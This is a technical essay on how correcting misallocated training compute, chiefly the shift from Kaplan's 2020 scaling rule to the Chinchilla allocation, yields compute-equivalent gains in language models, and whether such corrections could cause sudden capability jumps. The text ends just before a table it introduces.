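# Correcting misallocated resources as a source of sudden gains in AI capability

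## What counts as misallocation, and how the gain from fixing it is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Developers train the model on a huge quantity of text, adjusting the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. The number of parameters, N, measures the model's size, and the number of training tokens, D, measures the amount of data.

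Loss measures the error in these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and a model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Nobody can fully predict what a person will write next, so the loss has a floor above zero that training can't remove. The part of the loss above this floor is called the reducible loss.

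Training costs compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the hardware carries out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate of it. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and for the whole run

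C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. This estimate leaves out some operations, such as some of those that relate each token to earlier ones, but they add little to the total for large models.

Developers usually know C in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Once C is fixed, so is the product of N and D, and doubling the model means halving the text. Both extremes are bad. A very small model cannot make use of all the text it trains on, and a very large one stops training long before it has learned what it could. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe the trade-off with a formula fitted to more than 400 training runs:

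L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the next term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last is the penalty for limited data. The compute-optimal allocation is the N and D that minimize L for a given C.

### Resources, allocation and new methods

A misallocation is a division of resources, or a choice of settings, that gives a worse result than another available with the same methods and budget. A recent case is LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens throughout a passage, whereas most language models write from left to right. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) puts the optimum for the same compute at 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. Doing better required only a different model size and number of training tokens, with no new ideas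 or additional chips. The best-known correction of this type came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

Slack is the total gain still available from all such corrections, without new methods or more resources. It is hard to measure because people would already have removed any slack they could locate exactly.

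Progress can also come from spending more on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A developer who trains last year's design on four times the compute will get a better model without having found a better way to train. New methods are a third source of progress. Before 2017 the usual design for language models was the LSTM, which reads a text one token after another. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes all the tokens of a passage at once, and changing N and D in an LSTM could not have produced that design.

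Some gains are hard to classify. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each adjustment, is an example. The best value for a small model can be a poor one for a large model, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that large models are so expensive that developers can typically train them only once. Suppose that a new theory lets developers work out the right value for a large model from small runs. (Hoffmann and colleagues cite work by Yang and others in 2021 on choosing settings such as the learning rate.) The old choice looks like a misallocation because the better value was always available, but the gain also looks like the result of a new method because nobody could have found that value on the old budget.

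One workable rule is that the old choice was a misallocation if the old team could have got the better model by typing a better setting into their existing code. The theory that led to the better setting then counts as a method for finding it. The setting has to be short, because otherwise it could include all of the finished model's parameters, and everything would count as misallocation.

The rule matters for optimizers, the procedures that use prediction errors to adjust a model's parameters. Researchers long thought that plain SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Later work found that the gap nearly closes with the right settings. When Gundlach and colleagues ran SGD with those settings, Adam's remaining advantage was equivalent to 1.67 times the compute. Part of Adam's apparent superiority had come from running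 SGD with poor settings.

Improvements in data are harder to classify. In 2019 an open collection of training text held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how, by 2025, open collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Spending a fixed budget on the cleaner half of an existing collection is allocation, while building the classifier is a new method. Most improvements in data mix the two, so any split between them is partly a matter of judgment.

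### The compute-equivalent gain

Comparing these sources of progress requires a common unit, and training compute is the obvious candidate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the gain from techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the improvement and then with it. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved recipe would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so an improvement that raises performance as much as training with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

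That figure holds for one benchmark, one family of models and one scale. Teaching a model to use a calculator may help as much as a large increase in training compute on arithmetic problems and not at all elsewhere, whereas extra training compute tends to help on all tasks. Davidson and colleagues also require the original model in the comparison to be compute-optimal. If the old model's compute was badly allocated and the new one's was not, the gain attributed to the new method will include the gain from fixing the allocation.

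Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function of compute. They define the gain f(C) so that the new way of training, A′, at compute C/f(C) matches the old way, A, at compute C. They count everything except compute as part of the algorithm, including the split between parameters and data, so f can measure the gain from a reallocation or a new architecture.

For example, with a budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations, the best model under the formula above has about 4.1 billion parameters, using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit (E = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain from moving to the optimum.

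| Model size | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Gain from correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too small | 0.41 billion | 2,440 billion | 2.309 | 4.9 |
| 2 times too small | 2.05 billion | 488 billion | 2.186 | 1.16 |
| Optimal | 4.1 billion | 244 billion | 2.175 | 1 |
| 2 times too large | 8.2 billion | 122 billion | 2.186 | 1.16 |
| 10 times too large | 41 billion | 24 billion | 2.297 | 4.3 |

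The team with the 41-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a quarter of its compute. A team that was off by a factor of two wasted only about a seventh. Loss rises slowly near the best allocation and steeply further away, so fixing a terrible allocation gains far more than perfecting a roughly correct one. LLaDA was off by about a factor of two, a clear misallocation, but it wasted little compute if loss follows a similar curve for diffusion models. That is a guess, because their constants differ.

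The exact optimum is debatable. This fit puts it at about 60 tokens per parameter, while the common rule of thumb, which *Power Lines* (2025) restates, is about 20. For this budget, the rule gives a model of about 7 billion parameters. Even if the fit is right, following the rule would waste only about a tenth of the compute.

### Constant gains and growing gains

Under this formula the last column of the table does not depend on the budget. A developer who always builds models ten times too large loses a factor of 4.3 at every scale, so f(C) is a constant. Now suppose the developer follows a rule that increases model size too fast as budgets grow. The models might be two times too large at one budget and ten times too large at a budget a few hundred times bigger. Correcting the rule then gives a scale-dependent gain, a factor of 1.16 at the smaller budget and 4.3 at the larger one. Such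 an error can do a lot of damage unnoticed, because developers test their rules in small experiments, where the error wastes the least compute.

New methods also differ in whether their gain is constant or depends on scale. On a graph of capability against compute, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes it, a constant gain shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent gain makes it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD stayed about the same across the scales they tested, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the lower loss of 2.5. Their fitted curves imply that the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. All of these models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters,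 so applying the curves to modern compute budgets is a large extrapolation.

A technique's gain can start below 1, meaning that it makes models worse at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without several well-known techniques. The ones they had classed as dependent on large compute made the smallest models worse.

### Two questions, and a test for a sudden jump

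Researchers usually estimate how much capability has risen, subtract what extra compute explains, and call the remainder algorithmic progress, because they rarely observe better allocation or better methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. The remainder combines corrected mistakes with inventions, so researchers can't tell from it alone how much of past progress was reallocation. It also leaves open whether the remaining misallocation could be fixed abruptly, because somebody notices an error that everyone has been making.

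The second question needs a definition of "abruptly" that allows a claim of abrupt progress to be proved false. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. If a quantity stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time ensures that a developer who releases nothing for two years and then lands on the old trend line isn't counted as having jumped. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial. That threshold suits technologies like steamships, but it would miss nearly everything of interest in AI, where a year-old model is already dated.

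A more useful threshold for AI is one year of progress at the earlier trend's rate. A rise in capability is sudden if it puts the best models at least that far above what the trend predicted, within about one cycle of model releases.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply a scale on which to apply this. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models and found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The top ten models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, so a surplus of 0.55 would stand well clear of the ordinary differences between developers. (Anyone applying the test to newer models should refit the trend first.)

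Their estimates can also be used to express the threshold in terms of compute. Multiplying training compute by some factor adds about 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor to the score, so a surplus of 0.55 units requires a compute-equivalent gain of about 26, all at once. The 0.168 is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, and using each generation separately gives values from 16 to almost 100. Correcting the tenfold error in the table would give a compute-equivalent gain of 4.3, which is below that whole range. It would add a little over five months of progress, which people would notice but which would fall short of a jump.

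A jump is also different from an acceleration. Fixing a constant misallocation raises the trend line once without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues look for changes in slope and find one in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. A single surprising model release is therefore weak evidence. The surplus should appear on many benchmarks and persist in later models.

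The cause of a jump in capability has to be checked separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for deciding when faster AI progress should trigger safety measures, warns that a break in the trend may simply reflect a sudden change in the amount of compute. To attribute a jump to corrected misallocation, one would have to show that compute had stayed on its usual path, and that rerunning the old recipe on the same compute budget, with only the allocation changed, recovers most of the gain.

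## Model size against training data: the Chinchilla correction

Between 2020 and 2022, developers of the largest language models spent nearly all of their extra compute on more parameters rather than more text. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, a group mostly at OpenAI, supported this choice. They had trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured how the loss fell as each quantity grew. Larger models learned more from each token, so they needed less text to reach the same loss. The group concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should build a very large model and stop training it well before it had learned all it could.

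"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues restate this as a rule that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

This advice corrected the usual practice of training a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues took that to mean a loss about 2% above the level that endless training would reach. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped at about 10% above its own limit, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. If that is right, their correction had a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 3, about the same as the gain from the later correction of their rule.

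### The models that followed

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 312 billion |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 316 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion |
| MT-NLG 530B (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 649 billion |

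The last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best model size, 1.3 billion parameters times C^0.73, with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their C is the least compute that could reach a given loss, about half of what a run at a practical batch size uses, so the calculation halves each model's budget first. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, it gives 4.68 billion parameters, the same figure Hoffmann and colleagues derived from the rule.

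*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as leading to large models such as GPT-3. This is broadly right, but OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. At GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives 312 billion parameters and only 168 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was a little over half the recommended size. Gopher was also too small by this standard. (The table uses the 6ND estimate of compute. With DeepMind's own, somewhat higher count for Gopher, the rule gives 485 billion parameters.) Hardware may be one reason, since Kaplan and colleagues remarked that hardware limits typically lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is optimal.

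From one model to the next, though, developers favored size over data even more than the rule recommended. MT-NLG used 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3, which under the rule called for a model 2.1 times larger and 1.3 times as much data. Its developers made it three times larger and trained it on slightly less data. Training on about 300 billion tokens seems to have become a convention. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many developers did this, following the GPT-3 setup as well as the scaling law.

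Google's LaMDA, a model for dialogue, was an exception. The published version of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues lists it at 137 billion parameters and 768 billion tokens. The preprint gave 168 billion tokens, which made LaMDA look as undertrained as the rest. So at least one large developer was already using several times more text per parameter than its competitors.

### Three estimates of the best size

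Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked the 2020 question again with larger models. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. They also matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, unlike in the earlier experiments. They estimated the best allocation of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

The first method used models with between 70 million and 10 billion parameters. The team trained each size for four different durations, the longest 16 times the shortest. Then, for each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and token count. Both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

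The second method fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, the researchers trained models of many sizes, with more text for the smaller ones so that every run at that budget used the same compute. Final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, and they fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for tokens. Repeating this on a different web dataset gave 0.50 and 0.50, and on computer code 0.53 and 0.47.

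The third approach was to fit the formula L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β to the final losses from both sets of runs together. In this fit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.46, and the optimal number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.54.

All three sets of exponents are close to one half, so model size and training data should grow by about the same factor. If the compute budget grows a hundredfold, both should grow about tenfold. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave optimal sizes of 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters, but DeepMind had built Gopher with 280 billion. By the first method, a model of that size would be optimal only with 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion training tokens.

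The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the third method reuses the runs from the other two. The largest budget in the second method was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's, so every conclusion about Gopher was an extrapolation. The previous rule had also gone wrong through extrapolation, so a test at full scale was worth the money.

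### Chinchilla against Gopher

The team first ran a small test. At 10²¹ operations, the best model size was 4.68 billion parameters according to the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion according to their own first method. They trained a model close to each size, using the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

For the large-scale test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

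| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA, no examples given | Factual recall | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples given | Factual recall | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
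| HellaSwag | Common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did worse on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. The gains were large on factual recall and reading but close to zero on two of the common-sense tests. This may be because the model was trained on four times as much text and so was exposed to more facts, though the experiment can't separate this from other explanations.

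Chinchilla's MMLU score exceeded forecasts, but that does not by itself show a sudden jump. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best model would score 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure in March 2022, more than a year early. Gopher, which used the old allocation, had already passed the first figure in 2021, so the forecasts were too pessimistic even before the allocation was corrected. A score can also exceed a forecast without departing from the trend in earlier scores.

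Nor was allocation the only thing that changed between the two models. Hoffmann and colleagues list four other differences:

- Chinchilla's optimizer was AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer that Gopher used.
- Its optimizer kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training.
- Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was slightly different and shared about 94% of its tokens with Gopher's.
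- The mix of sources in the training data shifted a little.

The first two differences clearly helped. In a comparison at 680 million parameters, the Chinchilla setup beat the Gopher setup. Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND estimate, although the DeepMind team put both at the same budget. These differences all favor Chinchilla, so the benchmark gaps overstate what the reallocation achieved. It is hard to know by how much, because nobody trained a 70-billion-parameter model with Gopher's exact recipe, and DeepMind had only these two runs to compare at large scale.

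### The penalty for a wrong size

The loss formula gives a cleaner way to price the mistake, because it isolates size and data from everything else. Suppose the budget is fixed, so that D = C/(6N). Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term, a/N^α, by about α percent, and raises the data term, b/D^β, by about β percent. At the best allocation these two changes cancel exactly:

α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β.

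Solving for N gives the best size,

N* = (αa/βb)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

and the best number of tokens is whatever the remaining budget allows, D* = C/(6N*).

Now suppose a developer builds a model k times larger than N* with the same compute, and so trains it on k times less text. The size term shrinks by a factor of k^α and the data term grows by a factor of k^β. At the optimum, the size term makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss and the data term makes up the other α/(α+β). The reducible loss therefore rises by a factor of

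R = (βk^(−α) + αk^β)/(α+β).

To express this in compute, note that a developer who always allocates perfectly sees the reducible loss fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Undoing a rise of R through better allocation is then worth as much as multiplying compute by

R^((α+β)/(αβ)).

With both exponents near 0.36, that outer power is about 5.6, so each 1% of excess reducible loss costs nearly 6% more compute.

| Error in model size | Rise in reducible loss if too large | Compute cost if too large | Compute cost if too small |
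|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% | 1.19 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 times | 13% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 36% | 5.6 times | 5.4 times |
| 60 times | 130% | 108 times | 92 times |

Near the optimum, a slightly oversized model loses almost exactly as much from having less data as it gains from its size, so the extra compute it needs is small and grows with the square of the error. For modest errors, a model k times the optimal size needs about exp(0.36 × (ln k)²) times as much compute to reach the same loss. An error of 10% in size therefore adds about a third of a percent to the compute, and an error of a factor of two adds about a fifth. Far from the optimum, the two effects no longer cancel. For a hugely oversized model, the shortage of data accounts for nearly all the reducible loss, and each further doubling of the size roughly quadruples the compute needed.

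Kaplan and colleagues had also found that performance changed little near the best model size. In their analysis, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The two teams agreed fairly well about how performance changed around the best size, but disagreed about what that size was.

Published penalty figures can look inconsistent because there are two ways to measure how oversized a model is. The blog Educating Silicon calculated a similar table from the same corrected formula and got 1.59 for a model four times too large and 2.88 for one ten times too large. Its figures are lower because it compares each model with the best model that reaches the same loss, which is smaller and needs less compute than the best model for the same budget. The two tables match once they use the same definition.

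### Correcting the correction

The exponents near 0.36 come from a later correction of DeepMind's own fit. The results of DeepMind's third method had never quite matched those of the other two. Its coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color. They left five badly fitting runs out of the new fit.

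| | E | a | α | b | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original paper had two problems. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the much smaller result led their fitting program to stop before it had found the best values. They confirmed this after seeing the replication. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

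The original error bars were a clue to the problem. They put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken around 600,000 training runs. The refit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. These results agree with the first two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

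In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs printed beside them. They refitted the formula under three readings of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same constant, the best ratio changed but was still the same at all compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio drift as budgets grew, which is a more dangerous error for anyone extrapolating to larger models.

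### What the oversized models lost

The table below gives a compute-equivalent gain for each of the large models of the period, calculated by putting its parameters and tokens into the formulas above with the refit coefficients. None of the papers here reports these gains. For comparison, the last column uses the coefficients as DeepMind first printed them. The table includes PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 768 billion tokens, that came out just after Chinchilla.

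| Model | Best parameters, same compute | Best tokens, same compute | Times too large | Gain from correcting (refit) | Gain (original coefficients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 76 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 | 53 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| PaLM | 153 billion | 2.7 trillion | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Gopher | 67 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
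| MT-NLG 530B | 89 billion | 1.6 trillion | 6.0 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

Gopher had a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, for a reducible loss of 0.182. The best allocation of the same compute uses a smaller model trained on more data, which raises the size term to 0.083 but lowers the data term to 0.078, for a total of 0.161. DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute by training a model of about 47 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens.

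DeepMind's own estimate for PaLM is similar. The blog post *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put the best use of PaLM's compute at 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. It also noted that PaLM outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, as DeepMind's method predicted, because PaLM had about five times the compute. Under the refit, PaLM's poor allocation wasted a little over 40% of that compute but still left it well ahead of Chinchilla, so a larger budget can easily hide a misallocation of this size.

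Early guesses about Chinchilla's value were higher. One informal estimate, made by eye, put the gain at a factor of four or more, and a reply using the corrected formula lowered it to between 1.6 and 2. Both figures could seem reasonable given the table, where the original coefficients give 3.9 for Gopher and the refit gives 2.0, about half as much. The range of 1.6 to 2 matches GPT-3 and Gopher almost exactly but is too low for MT-NLG. A developer who had strictly followed the 2020 rule would also have lost more than that range suggests, a factor of 2.9 at GPT-3's budget and 3.3 at Gopher's.

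The estimated gain of 2.0 for Gopher depends mostly on the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. If the best ratio were 10 tokens per parameter, the gain would be about 1.5, and at 40 it would be about 3.0. The figure for MT-NLG is less certain and may be too low. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets, so the formula seems to underestimate how much loss rises when a model has very little data for its size. MT-NLG had 0.5 tokens per parameter, which is close to that range.

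The measured gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is also larger than the formula predicts. The predicted difference in loss is 0.026 per token, or about 0.009 bits per byte if a token averages 4.3 characters, as it did in the 2020 experiments. DeepMind compared the two models on 19 subsets of the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text. The gaps ranged from 0.018 to 0.108 bits per byte, with a median of 0.031, more than three times the prediction. Some of the excess probably comes from Chinchilla's better optimizer setup. Some may come from overlap between the training data and the test text, which Hoffmann and colleagues warn could inflate Chinchilla's results because it was trained on four times as much data. The formula's coefficients were also fitted to DeepMind's own training text and may not apply to the Pile.

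Even a threefold gain falls far short of the roughly 26-fold gain that a sudden jump would require. Under the refit, correcting model size alone would reach that threshold only if developers had been building models about 27 times too large. The training figure leaves out the savings from running a smaller model, however. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it cost roughly a quarter as much to run each time somebody used it.

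The correction would have produced a larger gain if it had come later. The 2020 rule and the refit agree that the best model for a budget of about 10²⁰ operations has about 0.8 billion parameters, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. Above that budget, the rule's models become oversized by a further factor of 1.65 with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²¹ operations, where DeepMind ran its small test, the error wasted only about a tenth of the compute. At 10²⁶ operations, the rule gives a model of 21 trillion parameters where the refit gives about 1 trillion, and following the rule would take 17 times as much compute as necessary. Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their formulas to hold that far. They had noticed that two of their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scale, and estimated that the breakdown would come at or before roughly 10²⁴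 operations, give or take a factor of ten. MT-NLG's training run used about 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

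## Why the first scaling law was wrong, and whether current ones are

The 2020 rule increased model size in proportion to C^0.73, and the 2022 rule in proportion to roughly C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate caused the difference. This was the main published explanation for two years, but it was mostly wrong. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run because smaller adjustments near the end reduce the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decay for very long runs but measured the loss early, when the learning rate had hardly fallen, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a decay matched to their length.

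### Removing the causes one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the 2020 experiment and then repaired it step by step. They used more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. For each version of the experiment, they found the model size with the lowest loss at a series of compute budgets, up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and fitted an exponent to those sizes. These are the results on a collection called RefinedWeb:

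| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

On the other collection, the exponent fell from 0.86 to 0.52.

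The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had two exponents. Their runs gave 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. Porian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the lower figure, getting 0.72 when they tuned the optimizer but left the first two faults in place.

The biggest single correction was to count the language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them here. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. That omits 8% of the parameters in the largest of the 16 models, but 94% in the smallest. From the smallest model to the largest, the true size grows 174-fold, while the size without the last layer grows about 2,500-fold. This made the best size seem to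 rise with compute much faster than it did.

Warmup is the start of a training run, when developers raise the learning rate from near zero to its full value. The 2020 setup used the same 1.57-billion-token warmup for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model should train on only about 100 million tokens, so it would stop with the learning rate at 7% of its full value. Small models had to train on far more text than they should have needed just to finish warmup, which made data look very valuable at small budgets. A 901-million-parameter model should train on 18 billion tokens, so the same warmup takes up less than a tenth of its run. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters.

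Batch size caused a similar problem, because with about 524,000 tokens in each batch, a 5-million-parameter model gets only about 200 updates from 100 million tokens. The tuned batch sizes ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. With those settings, extending the fitted line to Chinchilla's compute budget gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

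Hoffmann and colleagues were right that the 2020 runs had almost no decay. The 2020 schedule spread it over 131 billion tokens, and at these budgets the best run never used more than 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. But adding proper decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final version reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets. It just has little effect on how to divide the compute. (Warmup is also part of a learning rate schedule, so a generous reader could give Hoffmann and colleagues partial credit. Their evidence, though, varied only the decay.)

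### A simpler explanation

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was true and worked out, mainly with algebra, what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured using their own method of counting.

The 2020 counts left out the embedding, a table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. From DeepMind's published model designs, Pearce and Song estimated that a model with M parameters outside this table has a total of about

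M + 47,491 × M^(1/3).

The table makes up about half the model when M is 10 million, but only about 1% when M is 10 billion. They then simulated 20 models with M from 790 up to 1.58 billion, close to the 2020 range, and fitted an exponent to the best sizes. The exponent was 0.78 with the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, and 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. No single power law is correct in this simulation, because the exponent falls from about 0.76 for the smallest models toward 0.51 for large ones. The fitted value therefore depends on which model sizes the researcher measures.

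Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out those in the embedding. Using several learning-rate decay schedules per model size, as in 2022, instead of one, as in 2020, raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

Both papers find the counting error, but they differ on how much it explains. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34, although these shares could change if they had made the repairs in a different order. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73. That result depends on applying the Chinchilla formula to models with under half a million parameters in total, about a hundredth of the size of the smallest model DeepMind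 trained. The simulation also can't show the effect of a bad warmup, because the formula doesn't include warmup. The step-by-step reproduction by Porian and colleagues is better evidence of how much the counting error explains, because it used real runs at roughly the scale of the original study, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments.

### From a small fault to a large misallocation

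All of these faults nearly disappear in large models, and that is why they did so much damage. A miscount that inflated every model's size by 10% would have shifted the whole line and left its slope alone. A miscount that is huge in small models and negligible in large ones tilts the line, and a tilt gets worse the further anyone extends it. If the exponent is wrong by δ, and the line gives the right size at the largest budget tested, C₀, then the recommended size at budget C is wrong by a factor of

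(C/C₀)^δ.

Chinchilla's budget was about 23,000 times the largest budget in Porian and colleagues' fits. The next table extends each of their exponents that far, assuming each line gives the right model size at the largest budget tested. The last column uses the penalty formula from the Chinchilla correction, with the refit constants.

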